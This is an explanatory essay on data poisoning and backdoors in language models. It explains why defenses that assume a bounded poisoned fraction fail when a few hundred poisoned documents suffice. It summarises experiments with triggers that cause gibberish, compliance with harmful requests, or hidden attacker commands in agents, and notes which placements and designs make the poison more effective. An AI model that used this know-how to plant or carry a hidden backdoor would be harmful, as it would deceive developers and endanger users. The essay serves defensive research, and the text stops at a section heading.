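# Why poisoning defenses that assume a bounded fraction fail against attacks of a few hundred examples

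## Counting poison by share and by number

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. A training set may hold anything from a few thousand labeled pictures to hundreds of billions of words of web text, and the model learns whatever patterns the set contains. Someone who can add to or alter part of that set can change how the model behaves without modifying it directly.

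Poisoning is older than today's language models. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. Researchers generated fake network traffic to mislead a system that wrote signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters came two years later. Large language models have made the problem more pressing because their developers gather much of the training text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

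Many defenses are designed to work as long as the poisoned share of the training set stays below some limit, such as 1%. Experiments on language models suggest that an attacker needs a roughly constant number of examples, a few hundred in some cases, whatever the size of the set. In a very large dataset, a few hundred examples are far less than 1%, so in theory these defenses should easily stop the attack.

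### What the attacker wants

In an availability attack, the attacker tries to make the model worse at everything. The spam attack was of this kind. The attackers wrote "spam" emails full of words that normally appear in legitimate mail, and a filter trained on them began to block legitimate mail as well. Such attacks show up in ordinary accuracy figures. NIST notes that an attacker who only mislabels training examples may need to mislabel a large percentage of the training set to degrade the whole model.

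A targeted attack aims at one input, or a handful, chosen in advance. For example, the attacker might want a malware scanner to pass one particular file as harmless and not care how it treats other files. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) studies this case, in which the attacker knows the test input and the developer does not. The model's average accuracy may hardly change, since a single input has almost no effect on an average.

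A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. In the first backdoor attack by poisoning, BadNets (2017), Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of the training images and relabeled those images as a class they had chosen. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. In a language model, the trigger can be a short phrase, and the planted behavior can be gibberish or compliance with a harmful request that the model would otherwise refuse.

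Two numbers measure how well a backdoor works. The first is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behavior, which the attacker wants to be high. The second is performance on clean inputs, which should stay unchanged so that nobody becomes suspicious. A developer who does not know the trigger can only measure performance on clean inputs, which may look normal. Unlike other poisoners, a backdoor attacker also needs a way to get the trigger into the model's input after deployment.

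### What the attacker may change

Gao and colleagues formally define an attacker who can change up to a given number of examples by inserting new ones, deleting existing ones, replacing existing ones with anything, or changing only the labels. They also define a combined attacker who both deletes and inserts. Insertion is the natural case for text from the web, since publishing a page is easier than removing somebody else's. Deletion has received little attention. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* and found that almost all the work relies on inserting or substituting text.

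Sometimes the attacker cannot choose the labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but anti-virus signatures determine whether it is labeled as malware. Researchers call poisoning under this restriction "clean-label", and according to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples.

These distinctions matter because a guarantee holds only for the changes that its proof covers. A proof that covers only relabeling gives no guarantee against an attacker who inserts new documents. Limiting the number of bad examples also doesn't help against model poisoning, where, as Fendley and colleagues explain, the attacker controls the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model.

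### The same 250 examples in three datasets

Three quantities are enough to compare the defenses: the number of training examples, N; the number of those the attacker controls, called the poison count, m; and the poisoned fraction, η = m/N. Much of the literature reports only η, often under the name "poison rate". A fixed-count attacker controls the same number of examples as N grows, so η shrinks toward zero.

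The table takes an attacker with 250 examples and compares them with a guarantee that holds for any poisoned fraction up to 1%.

| Training examples (N) | 250 poisons as a fraction (η) | Poisons that a guarantee at η = 1% covers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.000025% | 10,000,000 |

In the smallest dataset, the attacker's 250 examples exceed the limit, so the guarantee does not apply. At N = 25,000 they make up exactly 1%. As the dataset grows beyond that, their share falls further below the limit. With a million examples, the guarantee covers 40 times as many poisoned examples as the attacker has, and with a billion it covers 40,000 times as many.

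A limit of about 1% is a reasonable guess about real attackers. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that someone could tamper with up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Even that would poison only about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset for training language models. So if these defenses fail against 250 documents, it cannot be because the attacker had more poison than the defenders allowed for.

For language models, N grows predictably with model size. Compute-optimal training divides a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data to get the best model. The usual rule of thumb, from Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, is roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore gets ten times as much text.

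Under this rule, it matters a great deal whether the attacker is assumed to control a share of the data or a fixed number of examples. Earlier experiments on language models gave the attacker 0.1% of the training data. For a model with 600 million parameters, trained on 12 billion tokens, that is about 7,000 poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens each. For a model with 13 billion parameters, it is about 155,000. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) planted a working backdoor at both sizes with the same 250 documents, or 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smaller model's training text and 0.00016% of the larger one's. Assuming a fixed percentage therefore makes large models seem harder to poison than they are, because it implies that the attacker must write many more documents. The number needed does vary between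 settings. In the fine-tuning runs of *SilentCall* (2026), backdoors became common only from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

### Why the fraction became the usual unit

Measuring poison by its share was a sensible choice for the problems that statisticians and learning theorists were trying to solve.

Statisticians have worried about bad data since the 1960s. One extreme outlier can move the average of a million measurements as far as an attacker likes, so an attack on the average needs only m = 1 bad point. Robust estimators, such as the median, prevent this, but they cannot remove the effect of a constant share of bad data. In Peter Huber's classic model, the data come from a mixture P = (1 − η)X + ηQ, where X is the distribution the statistician wants to learn about and the adversary chooses Q. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*,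 work with a stronger adversary, who looks at all N samples and replaces up to ηN of them with arbitrary points.

The error of an estimate shrinks toward zero as a clean sample grows, but not when a fixed fraction η of the data is contaminated. If the centers of two bell curves lie a small distance apart, proportional to η, the adversary can choose one Q for the first curve and another for the second so that the two mixtures are identical. No amount of data will then show which curve is the true one, so any estimate must be wrong by an amount on the order of η in at least one of the two cases. Because this limit depends on the fraction and not on the sample size, η is the obvious measure of the adversary's power.

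Learning theory separately came to measure poison as a share of the data. In 1985 Leslie Valiant proposed a model of malicious errors, which Kearns and Li developed further in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. Each time the learning algorithm requests an example, there is a fixed probability that an adversary supplies it and can make it anything. The expected number of bad examples therefore grows in proportion to the number requested. A later and harsher model, nasty noise, lets the adversary see the whole dataset before choosing which examples to corrupt. The number of corrupted examples is still random and averages ηN, where η is the noise rate and N is the size of the dataset. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, point out that in both models the noise rate is essentially a lower bound on the error any learning algorithm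 can achieve. They also note that both models closely resemble data poisoning.

These results are reassuring when the attacker wants to raise the average error. As η falls toward zero, so does the floor, and an attacker with a fixed number of poisoned examples becomes harmless in the limit, at least against an algorithm whose error is close to the floor.

A backdoor attacker cares about how the model behaves when it sees the trigger, not about its average error. Kearns and Li remark in passing that an algorithm can in effect "ignore" some examples because they may be so unlikely to appear in training that they add negligible error. This holds in their setting because training and test data come from the same distribution, so an example that is rare in training is also rare in testing. An attacker who picks a trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary text has picked such an example, but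 can type it into the deployed model as often as they like.

### Proofs that count examples

Some guarantees cover individual predictions and limit the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. A certificate is a proof that a prediction stays the same under any change of up to a stated number of training examples. The largest number it covers is the prediction's certified radius. If the radius for an input is 300, an attacker with 250 examples cannot change the prediction for that input, whichever examples they choose, provided they make only the kinds of change the proof allows. This is much closer to the guarantee needed against an attacker with a fixed number of examples.

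Gao and colleagues found that whether such certificates are possible depends on how fast the attacker's budget grows. If it grows more slowly than the dataset, any class of classifiers that is learnable without an attacker remains learnable, with certificates, even when the attacker can target a known test input. If the budget grows in proportion to the dataset, this can fail badly, and the attacker can potentially push the expected error to 100% even for simple linear classifiers. A fixed number of poisoned examples does not grow at all, so in theory the attacks that have caused so much trouble for language models are the easy case.

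This theorem shows that a fixed-count attacker can be beaten in principle, given enough data and a suitable learner, but it gives no reason to expect that a developer who trains one large model in the usual way will succeed. It applies to classifiers and assumes that some rule in the class makes no mistakes on clean data, which nobody can assume for a language model trained on web text. The learner in the proof is modeled on a voting scheme, in which many models trained on separate parts of the data decide together, rather than on ordinary training. The theorem also covers only attacks that happen entirely during training, whereas a backdoor attacker alters the test input too.

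### Three questions for any defense

An attacker who adds a fixed number of examples easily stays within the fraction that a defense assumes, so the defense must fail for some other reason. Three questions help to find that reason.

1. Does the guarantee cover what this attacker wants? A limit on average error may hold to the letter while the model obeys a trigger every time, because triggered inputs make up almost none of the data over which one takes the average.

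2. Does the defense still detect or outvote m poisons as N grows? Filters that search the training set for suspicious examples need those examples to stand out. NIST reports that such filtering achieves better results when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data and is less effective against stealthy attacks, which is bad news if a few hundred documents are enough. A voting defense relies on the poison reaching too few of the voters to change the result, so what matters there is m against the number of voters.

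3. What does the defense cost at that size? The price may be accuracy, computing power or both. Under compute-optimal training a model ten times larger also needs ten times as much data, so it takes roughly a hundred times as much computation to train. A defense that requires many separate training runs may be cheap for a small image classifier and out of the question for a large language model, even if its proof is equally valid for both.

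## Evidence that attack success follows the number of poisoned examples

Most of the evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share comes from an October 2025 study by Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions. They planted backdoors while training models from scratch, resuming the training of an existing model, and fine-tuning finished models. Experiments in 2026 extended the result to a more elaborate behavior and raised doubts about how widely it applies.

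### Training from scratch

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on the compute-optimal amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the compute-optimal amount. Across all the models, the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times to allow for chance, which made 72 models.

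The poisoned examples were meant to make the model produce random text after the trigger. The researchers chose this behavior because they could measure it at any point during pretraining. They could not have measured a backdoor that unlocks harmful requests until the model had learned to refuse them.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. They had each model continue 300 excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded by then.

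The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, where Souly and colleagues report perplexity increases of more than 200 by the end of training. If success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

The backdoor also appeared at similar points in training. With 500 poisoned documents, all four models began to produce gibberish roughly a quarter of the way through, when they had processed about the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text. With 250, the models differed more. According to the charts Anthropic published with its summary of the study, the 600-million-parameter model responded last and showed the smallest rise in perplexity, even though its training data had the highest share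 of poison. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the 7-billion and 13-billion models.

### Model size and dataset size grew together

In this comparison, the larger models also trained on more clean text. The extra text might dilute the poison, but larger models learn more from each example. The number of poisoned documents needed could therefore stay the same because these two effects cancel out.

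Runs on half and double the usual amount of text help separate the effect of clean data from that of model size. In Anthropic's charts, the 600-million-parameter model began to respond after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, and the 2-billion-parameter model after roughly 100 to 200, regardless of how much clean text they trained on. This is good evidence that the amount of clean data alone makes little difference, but the runs cover only a fourfold range in that amount.

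In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) varied model size while keeping the training data fixed. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned to make the models run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. They gave each trained model 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the command. With the more effective trigger, the success rates were 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, from the smallest model to the largest. Larger models were easier to poison with the same data, which fits the idea that model size offsets some of the dilution of poisoned examples in larger datasets.

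An attacker doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because developers usually increase model size and data together. The question matters much more to a developer who hopes to dilute the poison by adding clean text without enlarging the model.

### Why the count might matter

Training from scratch takes too much compute to repeat for every variation, so Souly and colleagues ran further experiments on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. They continued training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from its halfway point, adding poisoned examples that taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. The poisoning rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Runs at very different rates reached similar attack success once they had processed the same number of poisoned examples, although the low-rate runs had processed much more clean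 text by then.

The researchers also poisoned copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of training. A batch is the group of examples a model processes before each parameter update. With the learning rate held constant, all three copies learned the backdoor after about four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, however much clean text they had already processed.

The number of poisoned examples was not the only factor, because the model needed more of them in total before the attack worked when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch. The shares tested were 10%, 25% and 50%.

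Souly and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. In each gradient step, the training algorithm calculates which small change to the parameters would reduce the model's error on one batch of examples, then makes that change. Ten poisoned examples in the same batch influence a single step, while ten spread over ten batches influence ten steps, each building on the changes made before it. Packing the poisoned examples into fewer batches would therefore make them less effective.

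The four batches of pure poison held 1,024 examples each, so the model processed about 4,100 poisoned examples in only four steps. The number of steps cannot be the full explanation either, because the attack needed slightly fewer steps when a larger share of each batch was poisoned. The paper presents the idea as a hypothesis that needs more work.

If the hypothesis is right, it would explain why the poisoned share of the training data matters so little. Suppose an attacker's 250 documents are scattered at random over 100,000 batches. The expected number of pairs that land in the same batch is about 0.3, so almost every poisoned document gets a separate gradient step. Doubling the clean data leaves the number of poisoned steps at about 250 and only makes the gaps between them longer. The hypothesis leaves open how much of each poisoned step the clean steps in between undo.

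### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or adapts it to a particular task. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when they came with a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. Attack success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and changed little as the fine-tuning dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

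They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface, although it needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. When they trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages instead, attack success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The result for the largest dataset is the least certain because the researchers could afford only one run for most of its settings.

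The design of the Llama experiment slightly limits how far its result generalizes. Each dataset contained as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, and the rest was harmless instructions. The larger datasets therefore had many more harmless instructions but no more refusals. A developer with a hundred times as much data would probably also have more refusals, which are the clean examples that most resemble the poisoned ones.

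The learning rate controls the size of each gradient step. When the researchers raised it sixteenfold for GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20, as one would expect if the backdoor builds up with each gradient step.

Poisoning worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through fine-tuning. Poison concentrated at the start mostly failed, because training on the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Poison at the end worked if there were about 100 examples or more, but not if the learning rate had already fallen close to zero. The number of poisoned examples therefore predicts attack success well only if the poison is well mixed and the training settings stay the same.

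### A behavior that needs about a thousand examples

The fine-tuning experiments in *SilentCall* (September 2026) involved a more complicated behavior in an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to other software. The poisoned agent did what the user asked, but under a certain condition it also issued a harmful command without mentioning it.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, 161 times. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They considered the backdoor installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

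No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when poison made up 49% of the training set. With about 1,000 or more, runs commonly installed it. There was no steady trend when runs were grouped by the share of poison instead.

Near the threshold, the outcome depended largely on chance. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. The runs ended with almost the same training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, so a developer monitoring the loss would have had no warning.

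The ratio of poisoned to clean examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. Of the 36 successful runs with no more poisoned than clean examples, 31 produced a model that issued the harmful command on at most 2% of ordinary requests. Only 7 of the 27 successful runs with more poisoned than clean examples did. Too much poison makes the model misbehave without the trigger, which is much easier to notice.

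These runs show that a high share of poison is not enough if the count is low. They are weaker evidence that a sufficient count works at any share, because the clean set never exceeded 3,181 examples, so 750 poisoned ones always made up at least 19% of the total. *SilentCall* concludes that a bigger clean dataset gives no protection against a fixed number of poisoned examples, but the experiment did not test a case such as a thousand poisoned examples among a million clean ones. The experiment also covers only one harmful command, one trigger and one model family.

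### Different behaviors need different numbers

The number of poisoned examples needed varies widely between behaviors. The table compares four cases. In the last, Hu and colleagues reduced the amount of poison for their 4-billion-parameter model while using the less effective of their two triggers.

| Planted behavior | Clean data | Result by number of poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, pretraining (Souly and colleagues) | 6 to 260 billion tokens | 100 failed, 250 worked |
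| Switch to German, fine-tuning of GPT-3.5-turbo (Souly and colleagues) | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | Over 80% success from 50 to 90 |
| Hidden harmful command, fine-tuning (*SilentCall*) | 795 to 3,181 examples | None below 750, common from about 1,000 |
| Running an attacker's command, pretraining followed by clean post-training (Hu and colleagues) | 100 billion tokens | 1.4% success at 2,500, 20.0% at about 500,000 |

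The first and last rows involve similar amounts of poisoned text. The 2,500 short documents that Hu and colleagues used came to about 500,000 tokens, and the 250 longer documents of Souly and colleagues came to 420,000. The documents of Souly and colleagues reliably made the model produce gibberish. In the Hu experiment, the model gave the attacker's command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Hu and colleagues could afford only one run at this level, and an intermediate level with about 50,000 documents did slightly worse, at 0.8%, so the exact figures mean little. But the model never gave the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the poisoning did leave a trace of the backdoor.

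How the attacker writes the documents can matter as much as how many there are. Hu and colleagues tried two designs for the poisoned documents, both at 0.1% of the training tokens. With the more effective trigger, one design succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model and the other on 3.2%. A threshold such as 250 documents therefore applies only to the behavior, kind of document and training conditions it was measured with, and a better attacker might need fewer.

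Hu and colleagues never changed the amount of clean text, so their results cannot show whether attack success depends on the number or the share of poisoned documents. They do show that one cannot assume a few hundred documents can plant every behavior an attacker wants.

### Whether the backdoor survives post-training

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers put it through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A backdoor planted in web text is of little use to an attacker if post-training removes it.

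Souly and colleagues did not test under realistic conditions whether further training removes a backdoor. They took models with the language-switching backdoor and trained them to answer in English even when the question was in German. Attack success fell almost to zero in Pythia, and about 100 such examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. These tests favored the defender because the training targeted the planted behavior, and a real developer would not know which behavior to correct.

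A year later, Hu and colleagues ran a fuller test, putting their poisoned models through three stages of clean post-training: imitation of good answers, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks with checkable results. None of this removed the backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the more effective trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. The less effective one worked on 13.1% and then 10.5%. Before post-training, that trigger had worked on only 0.4%, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. Checking a model straight after pretraining could therefore miss a backdoor that appears later.

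This shows that a pretraining backdoor can survive post-training when the attacker has around half a million documents. For an attacker with a fixed number of documents, in the hundreds or low thousands, the best evidence is the 1.4% result. Hu and colleagues list the work of Souly and colleagues among the studies in which pretraining backdoors survived post-training, but Souly and colleagues reported that their own backdoors did not survive it.

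### General damage does depend on the share

None of this means that the share of poison is irrelevant to everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, looked at how poison affects a model's performance on clean text. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their data contained poison, and measured the relative increase in perplexity, Δ. It roughly followed a power law,

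Δ ≈ C · η^a,

where η is the poisoned fraction and C and a are constants fitted to the results.

A model trained on clean data is near the minimum of its error on clean text. If a little poison moves the model a distance proportional to η, and the error curves smoothly around that minimum, the error should rise with η². The researchers prove that this holds under fairly general conditions, so it was surprising that the exponents they measured were not whole numbers. They suggest that the smooth approximation fails because rare examples account for an unusually large part of what the model learns.

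If an attacker adds a fixed number of examples m, then η = m/N, so this general damage shrinks as the dataset grows. Halder and colleagues did not measure backdoors, and they used larger shares of poison than most attack studies do. C and a also changed with model size and training length, so the formula cannot exactly predict the damage to a larger model. The shrinking damage is consistent with the finding that 250 documents can be enough for a backdoor, because a backdoor does not depend on general damage. A developer who looks for poison by measuring general performance has a smaller effect to detect as N grows.

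### How constant the number really is

Souly and colleagues call the required number of poisoned documents "near-constant", and the "near" matters because they tested 100 and 250 documents but nothing in between. The threshold could have risen from just over 100 for the smallest model to just under 250 for the largest without changing the results at the end of training. During training, larger models responded after fewer poisoned documents, which suggests that the threshold does not rise with model size, but three runs per setting are too few to rule out a slow increase.

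The researchers also searched for formulas that fit their results. For Pythia, the best fit did not depend on dataset size. For fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed grew with the logarithm of the logarithm of dataset size. Under the Llama formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises that number by only about three. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit about as well and that small changes to the data could produce a different one. The formulas are therefore a fair summary of the range tested but a poor basis for predictions far outside it.

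Commercial models are well outside the range the study tested. Dolma, an open dataset, contains three trillion tokens, more than eleven times as many as the largest dataset in the study. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviors.

Even if the number of poisoned documents needed grew with the dataset, it would still cause trouble for defenses that assume a bounded fraction, as long as it grew more slowly than the dataset. Suppose the threshold for gibberish rose from 100 to 250 documents between the smallest and largest models, and kept rising by the same factor each time the data doubled. At three trillion tokens, the attacker would need about 520 documents, or roughly 0.00003% of the training text, far below a limit of 1%.

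## Robust statistics limits average error, not behavior on a rare trigger

Robust statistics studies how to draw reliable conclusions from data that contain errors, outliers or deliberate fakes. It offers some of the oldest and best-understood defenses against poisoning. Its guarantees hold against an attacker with 250 documents in a very large dataset, but they only limit how far the attacker can shift an average, and a backdoor hardly changes the average.

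### The contamination model and the breakdown point

A contamination model defines what the attacker may do. In the strong model of Diakonikolas and Kane, the attacker may replace any ηN of the N examples. The defender may know η but not which examples are fake. An attacker who can only add documents has less power, so a guarantee for the strong model also holds against them.

The breakdown point is a simple measure of how well an estimate withstands such an attacker. David Donoho and Peter Huber defined it for finite samples in 1983. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) restates it as the smallest fraction of arbitrary values that can push the estimate as far as the attacker likes.

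The numbers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 have a mean and median of 6. If an attacker replaces the 4 with a million, the mean jumps to about 200,000, and a larger fake would move it further, but the median only moves to 7. If the attacker also replaces the 5 with a million, the median moves to 8, which is still one of the genuine numbers. The median becomes a million only if the attacker replaces a third number the same way.

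One fake among N values is enough to ruin the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/N. The median's breakdown point is about one half, or exactly 3/5 for five numbers, according to the formula in *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020). An attacker therefore needs about 130 million fakes to ruin the median of 260 million numbers.

The breakdown point is only the fraction of poisoned data at which the error can become unlimited. An attacker with less poison can still move the estimate somewhat, so a defender also needs a limit on the error below that fraction.

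### Why many dimensions make the problem harder

A training example is usually a long list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. A list of d numbers is a point in d dimensions. Diakonikolas and Kane note that taking the median of each coordinate separately can give a total error as large as η√d standard deviations, where η is the poisoned fraction. With 1% poison and 10,000 dimensions, the error can reach one standard deviation.

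Discarding distant points doesn't solve the problem either. Small deviations in each coordinate add up, so a typical clean point from a bell curve in d dimensions lies about √d standard deviations from the mean. With 10,000 dimensions, that is 100 standard deviations. An attacker can put all the fake points at this distance in the same direction. None of them is unusually far away, but if they make up 1% of the data, they move the mean by 0.01 × 100 = 1 standard deviation.

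Together, however, the fakes are easy to notice. If a fraction η of the points moves the mean by δ in some direction, those points must lie about δ/η from the true mean. They add about η(δ/η)² = δ²/η to the variance in that direction. In this example, they add about 100 to a variance that should be 1.

### The filtering algorithm

The filtering algorithm uses this extra variance to find the points distorting the mean. One version in the survey by Diakonikolas and Kane works as follows.

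1. Compute the mean of the points and find the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is no larger than clean data could plausibly produce, stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction. Keep the scores of the highest-scoring fraction η and set the rest to zero.
4. Reduce the weight of each point in proportion to its score, or remove points at random with probabilities proportional to their scores. Then go back to step 1.

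The filter inevitably removes some clean points, but the fakes account for at least half of the total score, so each round removes at least as many fakes as clean points on average. It also leaves some fakes in place. Fakes scattered in random directions largely cancel out and hardly affect the mean, so the filter doesn't need to remove them.

Suppose the variance of the clean data is at most σ² in every direction. With enough data, the distance between the filter's estimate μ̂ and the true mean μ is then

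‖μ̂ − μ‖ = O(σ√η),

which means at most a constant times σ√η. The number of dimensions does not appear in this error. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) extended filtering to data that meet only this weak condition on the variance, rather than data that closely follow a bell curve.

No algorithm can do much better under the same condition. Clean data might contain a fraction η of points that lie σ/√η away from the rest. These points add about η × σ²/η = σ² to the variance, which the condition allows, and move the mean by η × σ/√η = σ√η. A defender cannot tell from the data whether they are genuine or fake, so an error of this order is unavoidable.

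### From means to trained models

Training a model also uses an average, that of the gradients of individual examples. An example's gradient describes how a small change to the parameters would affect the model's loss on that example. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) therefore applies the filter to gradients.

Sever trains a model in the usual way and computes the gradient of every training example at the final parameters. It then finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes examples with high scores in that direction, and trains again. It repeats these steps until it finds nothing to remove.

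Sever guarantees that the final model is close to a critical point of the average loss on clean data, meaning that no small change to the parameters lowers that loss at a rate above O(σ√η), plus any imprecision in the training itself. Here σ now measures the spread of the clean gradients. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), the average loss is also close to its minimum. Neural network losses are not convex, so for them the guarantee covers only the critical point.

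Sever worked well against attacks on average accuracy. Diakonikolas and colleagues trained a spam filter on 4,137 Enron emails. Its test error was 3% before any poisoning. When they added 1% poison, the worst attack they tried raised Sever's error to 7.3%, while the other defenses had worst-case errors of 13.4% to 20.5%.

With 3% poison, Sever's error rose to 13.5% in the worst case. The trained model already predicted the false labels on some of the poisoned emails, so their gradients were zero and the filter did not remove them. The filter could detect them only after it had removed other poisoned emails and the model had changed. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% for the six most damaging attacks.

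### What the bound gives for 250 documents

The largest training run by Souly and colleagues used 260 billion tokens. If a typical document has about 1,000 tokens, that is 260 million documents, so 250 poisoned documents are about one in a million. The table shows how the error bound, without its constant, changes for the same 250 documents.

| Training examples (N) | Poisoned fraction (η) | Error bound (σ√η) |
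|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 0.16σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 0.016σ |
| 260,000,000 | about 0.0001% | about 0.001σ |

The guarantee for the largest dataset is about 160 times tighter than the one for the smallest. If the attacker has a fixed number of documents, every hundredfold increase in data reduces the error bound tenfold.

These figures leave out the ordinary error from estimating with a limited sample. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, 2020) gives the best possible error for σ = 1 as O(√η + √(d/N)). Since η = m/N, the second term is larger than the first whenever there are more dimensions than poisoned examples. A model with 13 billion parameters has gradients with 13 billion dimensions. If they vary about equally in every direction, the second term is about 7σ for 260 million documents, which is far too large for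 a useful guarantee.

The attacker does not cause this extra error, and real gradients may vary mostly in far fewer directions. But even a defender who achieved 0.001σ would not have ruled out a backdoor.

### How a backdoor fits within the permitted error

Let p be the probability that an ordinary input contains the trigger. The model's average error rate on ordinary inputs is then

average error = (1 − p) × error without the trigger + p × error with the trigger.

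If the backdoor makes the model fail on every triggered input and changes nothing else, the average error rises by at most p, the fraction of inputs that contain the trigger. For a trigger that appears in one in a billion inputs, that is at most 0.0000001 percentage points.

This number is not directly comparable with 0.001σ, which limits the error in a mean or a gradient rather than an error rate. But a limit on the average error rate would exclude the backdoor only if it were smaller than p, and the attacker chooses p. If the trigger is a random string that never occurs in ordinary text, p is zero, and a model that makes no errors on ordinary inputs could still have the backdoor.

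*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) measures loss on clean inputs separately from the attacker's success on triggered inputs. A robust-statistics guarantee limits only the loss on clean inputs, which a backdoor attacker also wants to keep low.

A spam filter with two input numbers shows how an attacker can achieve both at once. The first number, x₁, scores the wording of an email. It lies between −5 and −1 for spam and between 1 and 5 for legitimate mail. The second, x₂, is 1 if the email contains a certain odd string and 0 if it doesn't. No ordinary email contains the string. The filter delivers an email if

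w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0,

where training chooses the weights w₁ and w₂.

Any positive w₁ sorts all ordinary mail correctly, whatever the value of w₂, because x₂ is always zero in ordinary mail. Now the attacker adds one email with x₁ = −5 and x₂ = 1, labeled as legitimate. The filter fits this example only if w₂ is greater than 5w₁. It will then deliver every spam email that contains the string, because w₁x₁ is never lower than −5w₁. Its error on ordinary mail remains zero, however many clean emails the training set contains.

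Sever would not help here. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 12, for example, the hinge loss (a standard loss for such filters) is zero on every email, including the poisoned one. All the gradients are therefore zero, so they have no variance for Sever to detect. The average loss on clean data is as low as it can be, so Sever's guarantee holds, but the backdoor still works every time.

The example assumes that training fits every email. A filter trained with a penalty on large weights might ignore a single poisoned email in a large dataset.

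Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved a much more general version of this result. In their linear case, the clean data leave some dimensions unused, and the trigger moves inputs along one of them. The number of poisoned examples sufficient for the attack depends on the model's flexibility and the success rate the attacker wants, but not on the number of clean examples. They point out that the attack can therefore succeed with a vanishingly small poisoned fraction, as long as there are enough poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues observed a similar pattern in language models four years later.

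Manoj and Blum also define a problem's "memorization capacity" as the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that a model can label arbitrarily while still classifying ordinary data correctly with probability 1. Some simple problems have a memorization capacity of zero, and backdoor attacks on them fail. The theory covers binary classifiers that fit their training data as well as possible, so it suggests an explanation for the language-model results but does not prove one.

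### Guarantees about the parameters themselves

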